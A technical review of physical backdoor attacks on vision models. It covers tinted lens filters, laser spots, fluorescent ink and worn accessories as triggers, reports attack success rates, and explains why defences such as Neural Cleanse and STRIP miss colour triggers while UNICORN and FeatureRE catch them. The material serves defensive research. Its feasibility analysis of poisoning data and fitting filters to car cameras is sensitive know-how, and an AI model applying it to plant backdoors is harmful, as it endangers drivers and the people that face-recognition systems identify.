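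The researchers also photographed the real triggers on people other than the intended wearer. The model gave these people the target label 12.5% of the time with the beard and 13.9% with the sunglasses. To prevent this, the researchers changed how they made the poisoned samples, which cut the rates to 3.9% and 2.5%. The change barely affected the similar objects, which still activated the backdoor 49.7% and 0.9% of the time. Similarly, a lens backdoor trained to ignore random filters could still respond to a street lamp.

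## Filters compared with lamps, lasers, fluorescent ink and objects

Besides coloured filters, researchers have built backdoors that respond to sunglasses, laser spots, fluorescent ink and the traces that a particular phone leaves in its pictures. What an attacker can do with a trigger depends largely on where it is. A trigger on the camera affects every picture the camera takes, while one on an object, such as a sticker on a stop sign, affects pictures of that object from any camera whose model has the backdoor. If the trigger is a light, the attacker can switch it on and off.

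| Place | Trigger | Access needed | What people can see | Control over timing | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Coloured filter | Touch the camera once | Glass on the lens, tint in the pictures | None after fitting | Everything one camera sees |
| Camera | One phone's imaging traces | Take the picture with that phone | Nothing | Choice of phone | Every picture from that phone |
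| Light | Lamp | Place it near the subject | Light that may look ordinary | On and off | Whatever it lights |
| Light | Laser spot | A clear view of the sign | A bright spot while it is on | On and off | One sign at a time, for every passing camera |
| Object and light | Fluorescent ink | Touch the sign beforehand, then bring a lamp within a few metres | Nothing until the lamp is on | On and off | Prepared signs, for every passing camera |
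| Object | Sunglasses or similar | Wear it | An ordinary accessory | Put on and take off | One person, for every camera |
| Object | Sticker on a sign | Touch the sign | The sticker, at all times | None after fitting | One sign, for every passing camera |

A filter gives the attacker less control over timing than a lamp or laser. In the traffic-sign attack of Jiang and colleagues, the car would misread every sign of one category while the filter was on, so the attacker could not choose the junction where a misreading happened. But nobody has to wait beside the road, and the filter tints the whole image at any distance or angle from the sign.

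Triggers on objects lack that last advantage. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained an object detector with a trigger patch in the top left corner of its training images. When they tested the patch at 144 positions, the attack succeeded only about 4% of the time on average. They therefore switched to a mug, which they photographed from several angles and pasted into the training images at several sizes and positions.

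Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LASERGUIDER*, object to stickers and similar triggers for other reasons: the attacker has to touch the object, the trigger is visible before the attack starts, and each additional target needs its own trigger. A filter avoids only the last problem, because a single filter works on every sign the car passes.

### Worn objects

Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects, indoors and outdoors. They collected 3,205 pictures, 535 of them without a trigger, and used the pictures to adapt three pre-trained face-recognition networks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent when a quarter of the training images were poisoned, averaged over ten target classes.

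| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Sunglasses | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| White tape | 98 | 81 | 95 |
| Bandana | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Earrings | 69 | 85 | 58 |

The earrings also reduced clean accuracy the most, to 63% on DenseNet. Wenger and colleagues found that the earrings failed because of their position. Size does not explain the failure, because the tattoos were about as small. Moving the earrings onto the face raised their ASR on VGG16 from 69% to 99%, while moving the sunglasses off the face lowered theirs from 99% to 81%. The networks relied mainly on the middle of the face and little on its edges. A filter should avoid this problem because it tints the whole picture.

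Wenger and colleagues also tested weaker attackers. In one experiment, the attacker could poison pictures of only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset, and the target class was one of the other 65. Sunglasses still succeeded 100% of the time and the bandana 98%, but the dot stickers fell to 85% and the white tape to 68%.

In another experiment, Wenger and colleagues pasted digital sunglasses and bandanas into the training photographs. Real ones then activated the backdoor about as often as pasted ones. When Dao and colleagues poisoned with digital sunglasses, real ones activated the backdoor only 17.3% of the time. The amount of poisoning may explain the difference, as Wenger and colleagues poisoned up to 40% of the training set and Dao and colleagues less than 0.3%. The filter attack falls between them at 5%, but a tint is also easier to imitate than an object.

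### Lamps and lasers

The phone flashlight in *Appendix for Color Backdoor* is a lamp trigger, although Jiang and colleagues used it to demonstrate a colour shift. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024) concerns event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of ordinary pictures. The researchers flashed a household flashlight and a red laser pointer at the camera rather than the scene. The flashlight stopped working properly as a trigger when they moved further away, because its beam spread out, but the laser worked from every distance and position they tried.

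*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) uses smart LED bulbs whose flicker people do not notice but cameras record as coloured stripes. According to Xu and colleagues, the attack puts these stripes into the photograph that the victim registers with the system, which later mistakes the attacker for the victim when the attacker is under the same light. The attack does not change the model's training, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense. The lamp has to be very close to the face and the camera.

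Xu and colleagues wanted a trigger that works from further away. They drew red, green and blue laser spots on 5% of a set of 16,130 Chinese traffic-sign images and relabelled these as "stop and yield". To test the trigger, one person shone a laser pointer at real signs from more than 30 metres away while another photographed the signs with a phone from 5 to 30 metres. This produced 676 photographs with laser spots. The ASR on a ResNet-34 network was 90.5% for red, 93.2% for green and 95.3% for blue. A network without the backdoor assigned none of the photographs to the target class. The physical tests of colour filters did not include this check.

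These success rates are probably somewhat too high, because Xu and colleagues chose the size, opacity, position and central brightness of the drawn spots by measuring success on the same photographs that they used for the final result. Before they adjusted these settings, the attack succeeded less than 40% of the time. With the settings from ResNet-34, success on three other networks ranged from 71% to 99.5%, again on the same photographs.

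Their experiments also compared red and green spots of the same shape, so colour was the main difference between them. The filter tests lack such a comparison.

| Model trained with | ASR, red spots | ASR, green spots |
|---|---|---|
| Red spots | 90.5% | 5% |
| Green spots | 2% | 93.2% |

A network can therefore learn to respond to one colour and mostly ignore another, even in photographs of real signs. But red and green lasers differ far more in colour than two shades of orange glass do, so a similar test with filters could give a less clear result.

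A laser spot is easy to see while it is on. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FIGhost* that people could follow the light back to the attacker. Some spots also failed because they were too bright or too dim, and one overexposed blue spot resembled the arrow on a different sign.

### Fluorescent ink

Fluorescent ink is transparent in ordinary light and glows under ultraviolet (UV) light. The attacker paints it on a sign and later shines a UV lamp on it. *FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its backdoor as the first physical one with a trigger that becomes visible only under special light, but Yuan and colleagues had described a fluorescent-ink backdoor in May 2025.

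Wu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images with faint green quadrilaterals of various shapes. They then painted a real sign and lit it with a 120-watt UV flashlight, at distances of 1 to 4 metres and angles of up to 25 degrees to either side.

| Distance | ASR by day | ASR at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 m | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| 3 m | Pattern not clearly visible | 90–100% |
| 4 m | Pattern not clearly visible | 50–100% |

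Each range covers the results at different angles. All the results are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts at each combination of distance and angle, so small differences mean little. The failure beyond 2 metres in daylight is much clearer. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the beam spreading and becoming too weak to make the ink stand out. The ink is invisible until the attack, but in daylight someone has to bring a powerful lamp within 2 metres of the sign.

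Yuan and colleagues report a longer range. With the lamp and the camera both 5 metres from the sign, the attack succeeded on at least 98 of 104 photographs for every model and goal they tested. The models included object detectors and vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The light level was only 1,000 lux, roughly that of a very dull day and far below sunshine. Success dropped markedly when the camera was more than 20 metres away. Yuan and colleagues also assume an attacker who controls the training, while Wu and colleagues assume one who only supplies data.

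### One phone as the trigger

To build the camera-imaging backdoor described earlier, Guo, Zhong and colleagues photographed ten kinds of object with ten phone models, taking 200 pictures of each kind with each model. They then gave the training pictures from one phone the target label. Across four network architectures, at least 90.7% of that phone's other pictures triggered the backdoor. At least 94.9% of its pictures of objects outside the ten kinds also triggered it, so the network had not simply memorised what the phone had photographed.

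An inspector can't see any sign of the trigger on the camera or in the picture. But the attacker has to control the training and then get a picture from the right phone into the system. That suits someone who submits their own photographs, whereas a filter can turn another person's camera into a trigger. The experiment apparently used one phone of each model, so the backdoor may respond to the phone model rather than the individual phone, in which case pictures from any phone of that model would set it off.

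### Defence tests on these triggers

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) counted only one defence designed for physical backdoors, so Wenger et al. and Xu et al. tested general ones. Neural Cleanse examines the model using trigger inversion. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for training images that produce unusual activity inside the network. STRIP blends each incoming image with others and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant.

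| Defence | What the figures count | Worn objects | Laser spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Backdoored models detected | 0–60% | No rate given |
| Activation Clustering | Poisoned images found | 41–54% | 10% |
| Spectral Signatures | Poisoned images found | 41–45% | 8% |
| STRIP | Triggered pictures caught | 11–41% | 37% |

In the face-recognition tests, Activation Clustering flagged half the poisoned images but also 58% to 74% of the clean ones, so it did no better than picking images at random. Removing the images that Spectral Signatures flagged and retraining the network lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. When the trigger was a laser, Neural Cleanse rated 95% of the other labels as more suspicious than the real target.

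Xu and colleagues also tried a defence that is given the colour and shape of the laser spots and paints over anything similar. The attack still succeeded more than 48% of the time. Accuracy on normal signs fell by 14% because the defence also painted over parts of them.

Wu and colleagues focused on repairing a backdoored model. The table shows ASR / clean accuracy in per cent for German (GTSRB), Belgian (BelgiumTS) and Chinese (TSRD) signs. The four repair methods are mode connectivity repair (MCR), neural attention distillation (NAD), a method that trains the model to ignore the input changes that fool it (I-BAU), and a modified form of fine-tuning (FT-SAM).

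| Repair | GTSRB | BelgiumTS | TSRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.52 / 93.23 | 95.29 / 96.96 | 97.47 / 65.79 |
| MCR | 94.44 / 92.07 | 96.67 / 96.60 | 98.88 / 63.49 |
| NAD | 89.35 / 94.67 | 91.21 / 97.11 | 98.63 / 63.69 |
| I-BAU | 12.07 / 94.45 | 82.00 / 94.19 | 85.70 / 43.73 |
| FT-SAM | 0.52 / 95.51 | 93.86 / 95.06 | 76.71 / 59.67 |

FT-SAM almost eliminated the backdoor on the German signs but hardly affected it on the Belgian ones. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that may carry the backdoor, failed on the German signs but greatly weakened the attack on the other two datasets once it had removed more than 100 neurons. At least one method therefore worked fairly well on each dataset, but a defender would struggle to choose between them because measuring the ASR requires knowing the trigger. The backdoored models also passed Neural Cleanse on all three datasets.

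### Optical attacks that need no backdoor

Some optical attacks mislead models that nobody has tampered with. Hu and Shi's coloured films, described earlier, are one example. In *The Fluorescent Veil*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025) likewise design a fluorescent-ink pattern to fool an ordinary sign-recognition system.

He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, scratched a camera's transparent cover to mislead networks that judge distance from a single picture. When headlights or a bright reflection shine through the scratch, a streak appears near the vehicle and the network misjudges its distance. The researchers used a computer search to choose the position and angle of the scratches. In simulations on driving scenes, vehicles appeared up to 32% closer or 36% farther away than they were.

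For the physical test, they engraved acrylic and glass covers and filmed an approaching car with two synchronised cameras, one of which had a clean cover. In the strongest case, the network estimated the car's distance as about 26 metres instead of 20. With the car's lights off at night, the scratches changed the average estimate by less than 2%. A second camera without a filter would also improve tests of colour backdoors, because researchers could compare the model's predictions for the same scene with and without the trigger.

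Like a filter, a scratch needs access to the camera, but it needs no poisoned data. It is less dependable than a good backdoor. It works only when a bright light is in the right place, and scratches designed for one set of scenes kept between 24% and 92% of their effect in new scenes.

### Whether filter backdoors are a practical threat

Wenger and colleagues conclude that physical backdoors pose "a serious real-world threat". Their evidence comes from staged experiments, as does the evidence for lasers, ink and filters, and not from recorded attacks on working systems. The case for the threat therefore depends on whether an attacker could complete every step. For a filter on a car's camera, it has five premises:

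1. The attacker can poison the training data.
2. A developer trains a model on the data and installs it in cars.
3. The attacker can reach the camera of one of those cars.
4. Nobody notices the tint.
5. A chosen error is worth more to the attacker than a blocked lens.

Many developers use data from outside, which an attacker could poison. Wenger and colleagues note that large technology companies often pay crowdworkers to collect and clean data, and their experiment with 10 of 75 people suggests that control over part of a dataset can be enough. But a company that collects and labels its own pictures gives outsiders little opportunity, and poisoning 5% of a large dataset means mislabelling a great many signs. Poisoning a smaller share may not work. With fluorescent ink, a rate of 1% produced an ASR of 91% on GTSRB but only 9% on the smaller BelgiumTS. However, the attacker may be a contractor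 or an employee. Liu and colleagues point out in *DETOUR* that developers of object detectors commonly outsource training or adapt models from the internet. Someone who controls the training does not have to get mislabelled pictures past an inspector.

The attacker has to get the backdoored model into cars and find out which cars received it, but the developer may screen the data or retrain the model before any car uses it. Ordinary retraining may not remove the backdoor, however. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on clean images for 100 epochs, the attack success rate stayed above 85%. An attacker could check for the backdoor by testing the filter on another car of the same make and model. A harder problem is that a car may compare the sign with a map or with earlier pictures. The colour tests cover only the classifier, so they do not show how often a wrong label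 would change what the car does.

In many cars the forward camera sits behind the windscreen, so an attacker has to get inside the car to fit a filter to the lens. He et al. assume the attacker has time alone with the camera while the car is parked, serviced or inspected. A mechanic could manage this more easily than a passer-by. Access isn't a problem for attackers who own the camera. For example, someone who has to send a photograph of their face to prove their identity could put a filter over their own phone's camera, but the papers on colour triggers discussed here used road signs and general pictures, not faces.

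He and colleagues argue that a printed sticker on a lens has no innocent explanation, whereas a scratch looks like wear. A coloured filter is more like the sticker. The tint in the pictures is easier to miss than the filter itself, since people rarely look at what a driving camera records and white balance may remove part of the colour. The bigger problem for the attacker is that a driver will soon notice the car misreading every stop sign, although an attacker who wants a single accident may need only one journey.

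Anyone who can fit a filter can also put tape over the lens, without poisoning any data. But a covered lens is an obvious fault, and a well-designed car would warn the driver or stop relying on the camera. A backdoored classifier keeps working and reports a wrong sign that the attacker has chosen. This advantage is smaller over a scratched cover or one of Hu and Shi's films, which also leave the camera running. Compared with those, the backdoor mainly adds a specific wrong label for a specific kind of sign.

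The value of that label depends on the attacker's aim. Xu and colleagues concede that attackers may have no direct financial reason to target self-driving cars, and someone who only wants to cause a crash has easier ways to do it. But someone who wants a face-recognition system to accept them as a particular colleague needs that colleague's label, which covering the lens would not produce.

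## Why general backdoor defences often miss colour triggers

Researchers designed most of the well-known backdoor defences when the usual trigger was a small patch. Several work only if the trigger is confined to part of the image, whereas a tint covers all of it. In *Color Backdoor*, Jiang and colleagues report that their colour shift evaded Neural Cleanse, Grad-CAM, STRIP, spectral signatures and fine-pruning. The abstract of *Kaleidoscope* by Gong and colleagues describes their filter as robust to spectral signatures, STRIP and the detector MNTD, but gives no figures.

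| Defence | What the defender examines | Assumption about the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The model, using some clean images | It is small |
| Grad-CAM | The model's response to one image | It is confined to a small region |
| STRIP | Each incoming image | It still works after blending with another image |
| Spectral signatures | The training set | It makes poisoned images stand out inside the network |
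| Fine-pruning | The model, using some clean images | It relies on neurons that clean images rarely activate |
| MNTD | The model's outputs | It resembles the triggers used to train the detector |

A tint breaks some of these assumptions completely and others only in part.

### Searching for a small trigger

Neural Cleanse is a form of trigger inversion, which means that it searches a suspect model for the input change that would activate a backdoor. For each class, it looks for a pattern p and a mask m that turn clean images into that class:

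x′ = (1 − m) x + m p

Where the mask is 0, a pixel keeps its value, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. The search penalises the sum of the mask values, which favours small masks. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, it is probably the target class. An anomaly score measures how far that class's mask size is from the rest, and a score above 2 marks the model as backdoored.

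A colour shift s changes x to x + s. To have the same effect, the mask and pattern would have to satisfy

m (p − x) = s

Since s is fixed but x varies from pixel to pixel, a single mask and pattern can satisfy this equation only on average. For the earlier orange shift of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, and an average pixel value of 0.5 in each channel, adding 0.12 to the red channel requires a mask value of at least 0.12 / 0.5 = 0.24, because the pattern cannot exceed 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, the mask has this value at all 1,024 pixels and adds up to about 246, compared with 9 for a patch of 3 by 3 pixels.

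The mask is just as large when the colour is concentrated in one place. Solid orange over 24% of the pixels changes the picture's average colour as much as a 24% tint over all of them, and the mask adds up to 246 in both cases.

Neural Cleanse can usually find some pattern that fools even a clean model. If this takes a mask of, say, 60 pixels for an ordinary class, it will probably take about as many for the target class. The size penalty will then favour that accidental pattern over the tint, and the target class will look like any other. This fits the result in *Color Backdoor*, where the backdoored model's anomaly score was below 2 and close to a clean model's.

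Neural Cleanse's size penalty and the way its mask replaces pixels are enough to explain why it misses a uniform RGB shift. Jiang and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the trigger being more like a transformation than a static feature, but a uniform RGB shift is a static pattern that the attacker adds to every image.

The same weakness appears with photo filters. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) tested Neural Cleanse on 20 models with ordinary pixel triggers and 20 with Instagram filters. It detected 19 of the pixel-trigger models but only 2 of the filter models. In a separate comparison, the patterns it found for filter backdoors worked on only 64% to 74% of test images.

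Grad-CAM also needs a small trigger. In *Color Backdoor*, it highlighted a BadNets patch but not the tint. A person has to judge each map, so this test produced examples but no detection rate.

### Blending each input with clean images

STRIP blends each incoming image with several clean images and checks how much the predictions vary. A clean input usually gives varied predictions, because each blend contains a different second object. An input with a patch keeps giving the target class, because the patch shows through. STRIP measures the variety as entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to class i, and treats low entropy as a sign of a trigger.

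An equal blend of a tinted image x + s and a clean image c is

½ (x + s) + ½ c = ½ (x + c) + ½ s

so only half the tint is left. The orange shift falls from 31, 15 and 5 steps on the 8-bit scale to about 15, 8 and 3. A patch also loses half its contrast, but a black and white patch starts with a difference of 255 steps and has about 128 left. A real filter fades in the same way as the shift. If it has a gain of 0.4 in blue and the two images are equally bright, the blend has a gain of 0.7.

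Whether half the tint activates the backdoor depends on how wide a range of tints the trigger covers. In the earlier simplified example, the network treats each picture like the training images with the closest tint, so half the tint is exactly on the boundary between the trigger and an untinted picture. If the attacker has also added randomly tinted training images with correct labels, the boundary moves closer to the trigger and the blend no longer activates the backdoor. The colours of the clean image also shift each blend towards the trigger or away from it.

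Jiang and colleagues found that clean and tinted images had very similar entropy distributions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They conclude that blending destroys the trigger, which agrees with the calculation. They plot the distributions but give no detection rate, and they report no test of unequal blends. A blend with 80% of the incoming image would keep 80% of the tint, but a clean image would also dominate its blends and give steady predictions, so entropy would be less useful for telling the two apart.

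### Unusual activity inside the network

The spectral signatures defence searches the training set for poisoned images. For each label, the defender runs the images through the trained network and records the activity in one of its later layers. The method finds the direction in which this activity varies most, then removes the images that lie furthest out along it. This works only if poisoned and clean images differ enough to determine that direction.

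The number of poisoned images matters as well. Let ε be their share of the images with a given label, and let Δ be the distance between the average activity of the poisoned images and that of the clean ones. The difference between the two groups then contributes

ε (1 − ε) Δ²

to the variance along the line that joins their averages. The method has a good chance of finding the poisoned images when this exceeds the natural variance in every other direction.

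Jiang and colleagues ran their test on 5,000 clean and 500 triggered images from each dataset and found no clear separation between the two groups. Here ε is 0.09, and the formula gives 0.083 Δ². Their actual attack on CIFAR-10 would leave a stronger signal. It poisons 5% of the training set, which puts about 2,500 tinted images under the same label as 5,000 genuine ones. That makes ε one third, and the formula gives 0.222 Δ², or 2.7 times as much. A defender facing this attack might therefore do better than the test suggests.

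The paper also describes the 5,000 clean images only as randomly selected. If they came from all ten classes rather than just the target class, the differences between classes would have hidden the effect of the tint. Jiang and colleagues suggest another explanation: a patch affects a few neurons, while a colour shift affects most of them. That alone should not make the method fail, because it depends on the distance between the two groups, not on how many neurons contribute to that distance.

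Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, then briefly retrains the network. It assumes the backdoor uses neurons that do little else. A tint weakens this assumption because ordinary pictures also have an overall colour, so neurons that respond to colour are active on clean images.

*Color Backdoor* reports pruning the last convolutional layer until clean accuracy had dropped by more than 8%. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above clean accuracy throughout, so on CIFAR-10 it never fell much below 80%. The paper does not mention the retraining step.

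### A detector trained on other backdoors

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) uses a classifier to recognise backdoored models from their outputs, without searching for a trigger. To train this classifier, the defender first trains many small models, some of them with backdoors. The method's success depends on how well these practice backdoors represent the real one. If none of them uses a tint, the classifier may still detect some general trace of poisoning, but it has had no examples of how a colour backdoor affects a model's outputs.

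A related test suggests that such a detector can find some backdoors whose triggers cover the whole image. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) tried a classifier of this kind on models whose trigger was a slight warping of the picture. It found 16 of 20 backdoored models but also flagged 4 of 20 clean ones.

### Compression, resizing and retraining

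Some defences alter each incoming image in the hope of destroying the trigger. *Color Backdoor* covers three of them:

- DeepSweep retrains the model for five epochs on altered images and also alters the test images.
- ShrinkPad shrinks each test image by two pixels and fills the gap with black.
- JPEG compression saves each test image at 75% quality.

The table gives the ASR in per cent on CIFAR-10. The last column leaves out the undefended case, which the paper includes in its averages.

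| Trigger | No defence | DeepSweep | ShrinkPad | JPEG | Paper's average | Average of the three defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.98 | 54.64 | 75.20 | 41.56 | 67.85 | 57.13 |
| Blended picture | 96.03 | 53.20 | 17.25 | 16.72 | 45.80 | 29.06 |
| Reflection | 92.47 | 86.37 | 93.51 | 44.57 | 79.23 | 74.82 |
| Photo filter | 99.14 | 85.56 | 92.57 | 23.16 | 75.11 | 67.10 |
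| Colour shift | 97.55 | 87.64 | 93.61 | 96.89 | 93.92 | 92.71 |

The paper's average includes the undefended case, which makes every attack look more robust, especially the fragile ones. This understates the advantage of the paper's own attack, the colour shift. Its lead over the photo filter is about 19 points with the undefended case and 26 points without it.

Nearly all of that advantage comes from JPEG compression. Under DeepSweep and ShrinkPad, the success rates of the colour shift, the photo filter and the reflection are within about two points of one another. JPEG compression lowers the photo filter's success rate by 76 points and the colour shift's by less than one. It also lowers clean accuracy from 89.77% to 81.78%.

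The pattern is similar on the road signs in GTSRB. In *Appendix for Color Backdoor*, compression lowers the filter's rate from 99.17% to 39.57%, but the colour shift's rate only from 99.70% to 99.13%. The reflection trigger keeps 87.94%, about twice its rate on CIFAR-10, so the effect of compression also depends on the dataset.

### Why compression affects two whole-image triggers so differently

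Jiang and colleagues put the difference down to their search, although, as noted earlier, the search never scores processed images.

A better explanation for the colour shift is that JPEG keeps the average colour of each small block more accurately than its detail. At 75% quality with the standard settings, rounding changes a block's average by about half a level on a scale of 255, and JPEG rounds the finest detail about six times as coarsely. A uniform RGB shift changes only the averages, and the orange shift changes the colour component that carries red by between 8 and 9 levels, far more than the rounding can hide.

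This does not explain why the photo filter fails, because a photo filter usually changes the average colour of each block too. The network could have used that change but evidently relied mainly on something else. Instagram filters also alter contrast and treat dark and bright pixels differently, which gives the network other features to learn. Some of these could be in the fine detail that JPEG discards, but loss of detail can't be the whole explanation, because ShrinkPad also blurs the image slightly and leaves the filter's success rate at 92.57%. JPEG often stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, so the feature it removes may be fine variation in colour. *Color Backdoor* does not say which Instagram filter it used, which makes this hard to check.

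Testing a random colour shift, an optimised colour shift, a ready-made filter and an optimised filter would show whether colour triggers survive JPEG compression because they are uniform or because an optimisation search chose them. If the random shift survived and the optimised filter did not, the reason would be uniformity. If only the two optimised triggers survived, the reason would be the search.

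The test also compresses images only after training. Many cameras save pictures as JPEGs, so the training images may already have been compressed in the same way. A network trained on filtered images that had been compressed could learn whatever effect of the filter remained, and compression would then offer less protection than it did in this test.

### Trigger inversion that can represent a filter

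Newer inversion methods do not require the trigger to be a patch of pixels. UNICORN changes the Neural Cleanse formula to

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) φ(x) + m p)

where φ converts the image to another representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. Suppose φ separated a picture into its average colour and everything else. A mask over just three numbers could then tint the whole picture. UNICORN does not know the right representation in advance, so it trains two neural networks to act as φ and φ⁻¹ while it searches for the mask and pattern.

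Such a flexible search might find a way to change almost any model's predictions, so UNICORN needs limits. The mask can cover about 10% of the new representation, and the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and altered images must exceed 0.85. The trigger must also control the prediction through a small part of the network's internal activity, whatever the rest of the image contains. On one network, removing this last constraint cut the success of the recovered filters from 91–96% to 55–71%.

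Wang and colleagues compared UNICORN with Neural Cleanse and three related inversion methods. They used three Instagram filters called 1977, Kelvin and Moon, and gave each method ten clean images per class. Every figure in the table is out of 20 models.

| Method | Pixel triggers detected | Photo filters detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 0 |
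| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| Topological method | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| UNICORN | 19 | 20 | 1 |

FeatureRE, the method in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, starts from the similar observation that when a trigger is present, certain neurons take nearly the same values whatever else the image shows. It trains a network to alter images, searching for an alteration that produces such constant values and makes the classifier predict one class. It flags the classifier if the alteration succeeds on more than 80% of images. In the CIFAR-10 tests, FeatureRE detected 18 of 20 models with filter triggers and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. K-Arm again detected none, and another method, DeepInspect, detected 6.

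These results are good, but the samples are small. A method that detected 20 out of 20 could still have a true detection rate as low as 86%. One false alarm in 20 is also a problem if backdoors are rare. If 10 out of 1,000 models were backdoored, a detector that caught all 10 would also flag about 50 clean models, so five out of six alarms would be false.

Some false alarms come from features that naturally separate two classes. For example, the blue film made the classifier label a mud turtle as a jellyfish. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes a method called Ex-Ray, which checks whether a recovered trigger merely adds features that already distinguish the two classes inside the network. Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

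The filter tests for UNICORN and FeatureRE did not include a glass lens or the colour shifts from *Color Backdoor*. A uniform shift should be easier to represent than an Instagram filter, and it easily meets the SSIM limit. A backdoor that responds only to a narrow range of tints could be harder to find. Wang and colleagues point out that UNICORN's recovered triggers sometimes differ from the real ones and still work, because existing backdoors also respond to similar changes. An attacker who trains the model to ignore random tints, as in the traffic-sign attack, removes much of that tolerance.

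An attacker who controls training can also make the model harder for FeatureRE to detect. Wang and colleagues trained models with a patch trigger so that the backdoor's internal features were harder to separate from normal ones. This lowered FeatureRE's detection accuracy from 98% to 65%, but it also lowered the models' accuracy on clean images from 94.34% to 87.36%. An attacker who only supplies training data could not do this.

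### The TrojAI filter rounds

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested detectors on large collections of trained models. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) describes the programme's first three rounds, in which the models classified traffic signs and half of the models had backdoors. Round 1 had 1,000 models and used only coloured polygons as triggers. Rounds 2 and 3 had 1,104 and 1,008 models, and their triggers were either polygons or one of five Instagram filters.

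Detection was harder in the later rounds, but filters were only one of the changes. The number of classes rose from 5 to as many as 25, some backdoors affected only one or two classes, and the model architectures changed. A detector's overall score in Round 2 or 3 therefore doesn't show how well it detected filter backdoors. The programme's final report singles out filters as a difficulty because many inversion methods are designed for compact patches.

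Some defences avoid the problem by not reconstructing the trigger. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) looks for unusual values among the weights that lead to the target class. It reports high accuracy on the filter models, and explains that filters are difficult for other methods because they alter the whole image and their effect depends on its content. The TrojAI report found that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models, but that the traces become too faint to detect in large ones. The report describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach overall.

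With only five possible filters, a defender can also try them all. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) applies each known filter to clean images and checks whether the predictions collapse into one class. An optimised colour shift or a piece of tinted glass would not be among the known filters. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) addresses how defenders who cannot see inside the model can detect and remove varied triggers.

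### Defences designed for physical triggers

Some defences aimed at physical triggers rule out whole-image triggers from the start. ODSCAN, a TrojAI method for object detectors, searches only for polygon triggers. The final report justifies this by arguing that a trigger covering the whole image "requires changing the entire scene". A filter on the lens changes the whole image without anyone touching the scene. ODSCAN's average accuracy of 0.94 on 594 models therefore gives no reason to expect it to find a colour trigger.

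Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) made a similar choice in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*. Their method first searches for a pattern v that makes the network assign the image x + v to the target class. It then looks through 50 pictures of hats, sunglasses and other accessories for the one that best matches the pattern. For attacks with a single object, the right type and colour of object was among the top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a search that tried the objects one by one.

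The formula x + v can represent a colour shift exactly. One term in the search favours patterns with few edges, and a uniform tint has none. But another term penalises the pattern's total size to prevent triggers that spread across the whole image. Without that penalty, the search might work well for tints.

Even for objects, the method raises many false alarms. In a test described as covering 10 clean and 10 backdoored networks, it detected 94% of the backdoored networks and flagged half of the clean ones. (Ten networks cannot give a rate of 94%, so that figure must come from a different sample.)

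### Removing a filter backdoor

FeatureRE identifies the neurons that carry a backdoor, then reverses the sign of their output. Wang and colleagues compared this repair with NAD and I-BAU, two of the methods tried on the fluorescent-ink backdoor. They used CIFAR-10 models with a photo filter as the trigger and gave each method ten clean images per class.

| Repair | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
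| None | 98.98% | 91.30% |
| NAD | 28.23% | 81.66% |
| I-BAU | 18.22% | 87.45% |
| FeatureRE | 0.29% | 91.26% |

FeatureRE almost eliminated the response to the original filter with hardly any loss of performance. The backdoor may remain, however, because other patterns can still activate it after a defence has suppressed the original trigger. The TrojAI report calls complete removal an unsolved problem. NAD and I-BAU left the fluorescent-ink backdoor largely intact on some datasets, so their partial success against the filter may not be typical.

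### Whether the attack papers chose easy opponents

One possible objection is that researchers who propose an attack have a strong incentive to test it against old defences with little tuning. The publication dates support this. Spectral signatures and fine-pruning appeared in 2018, Neural Cleanse and STRIP in 2019, and *Color Backdoor* in 2023. FeatureRE and UNICORN, two newer inversion methods, came out too close to that paper for their absence to mean much. But the journal version by Jiang and colleagues, published more than a year later, repeats the tests of Neural Cleanse, Grad-CAM, fine-pruning and STRIP without adding either newer method.

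*Color Backdoor* also reports no test of the ABS scanner. This omission is harder to excuse, because the paper takes its photo-filter baseline from the 2019 ABS paper, and the scanner's developers had already tested it on filter triggers. In the FeatureRE comparison, ABS detected 13 of 20 models with filter backdoors and raised no false alarms, so at least one older defence can detect triggers that cover the whole image.

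This objection is weaker for Neural Cleanse, because its formula cannot express a tint with a small mask, however it is tuned. The UNICORN tests confirm the weakness, although a poor result for an older method also made UNICORN look better. The FeatureRE tests also used default settings for the competing methods, so some of those might have done better with more careful tuning.

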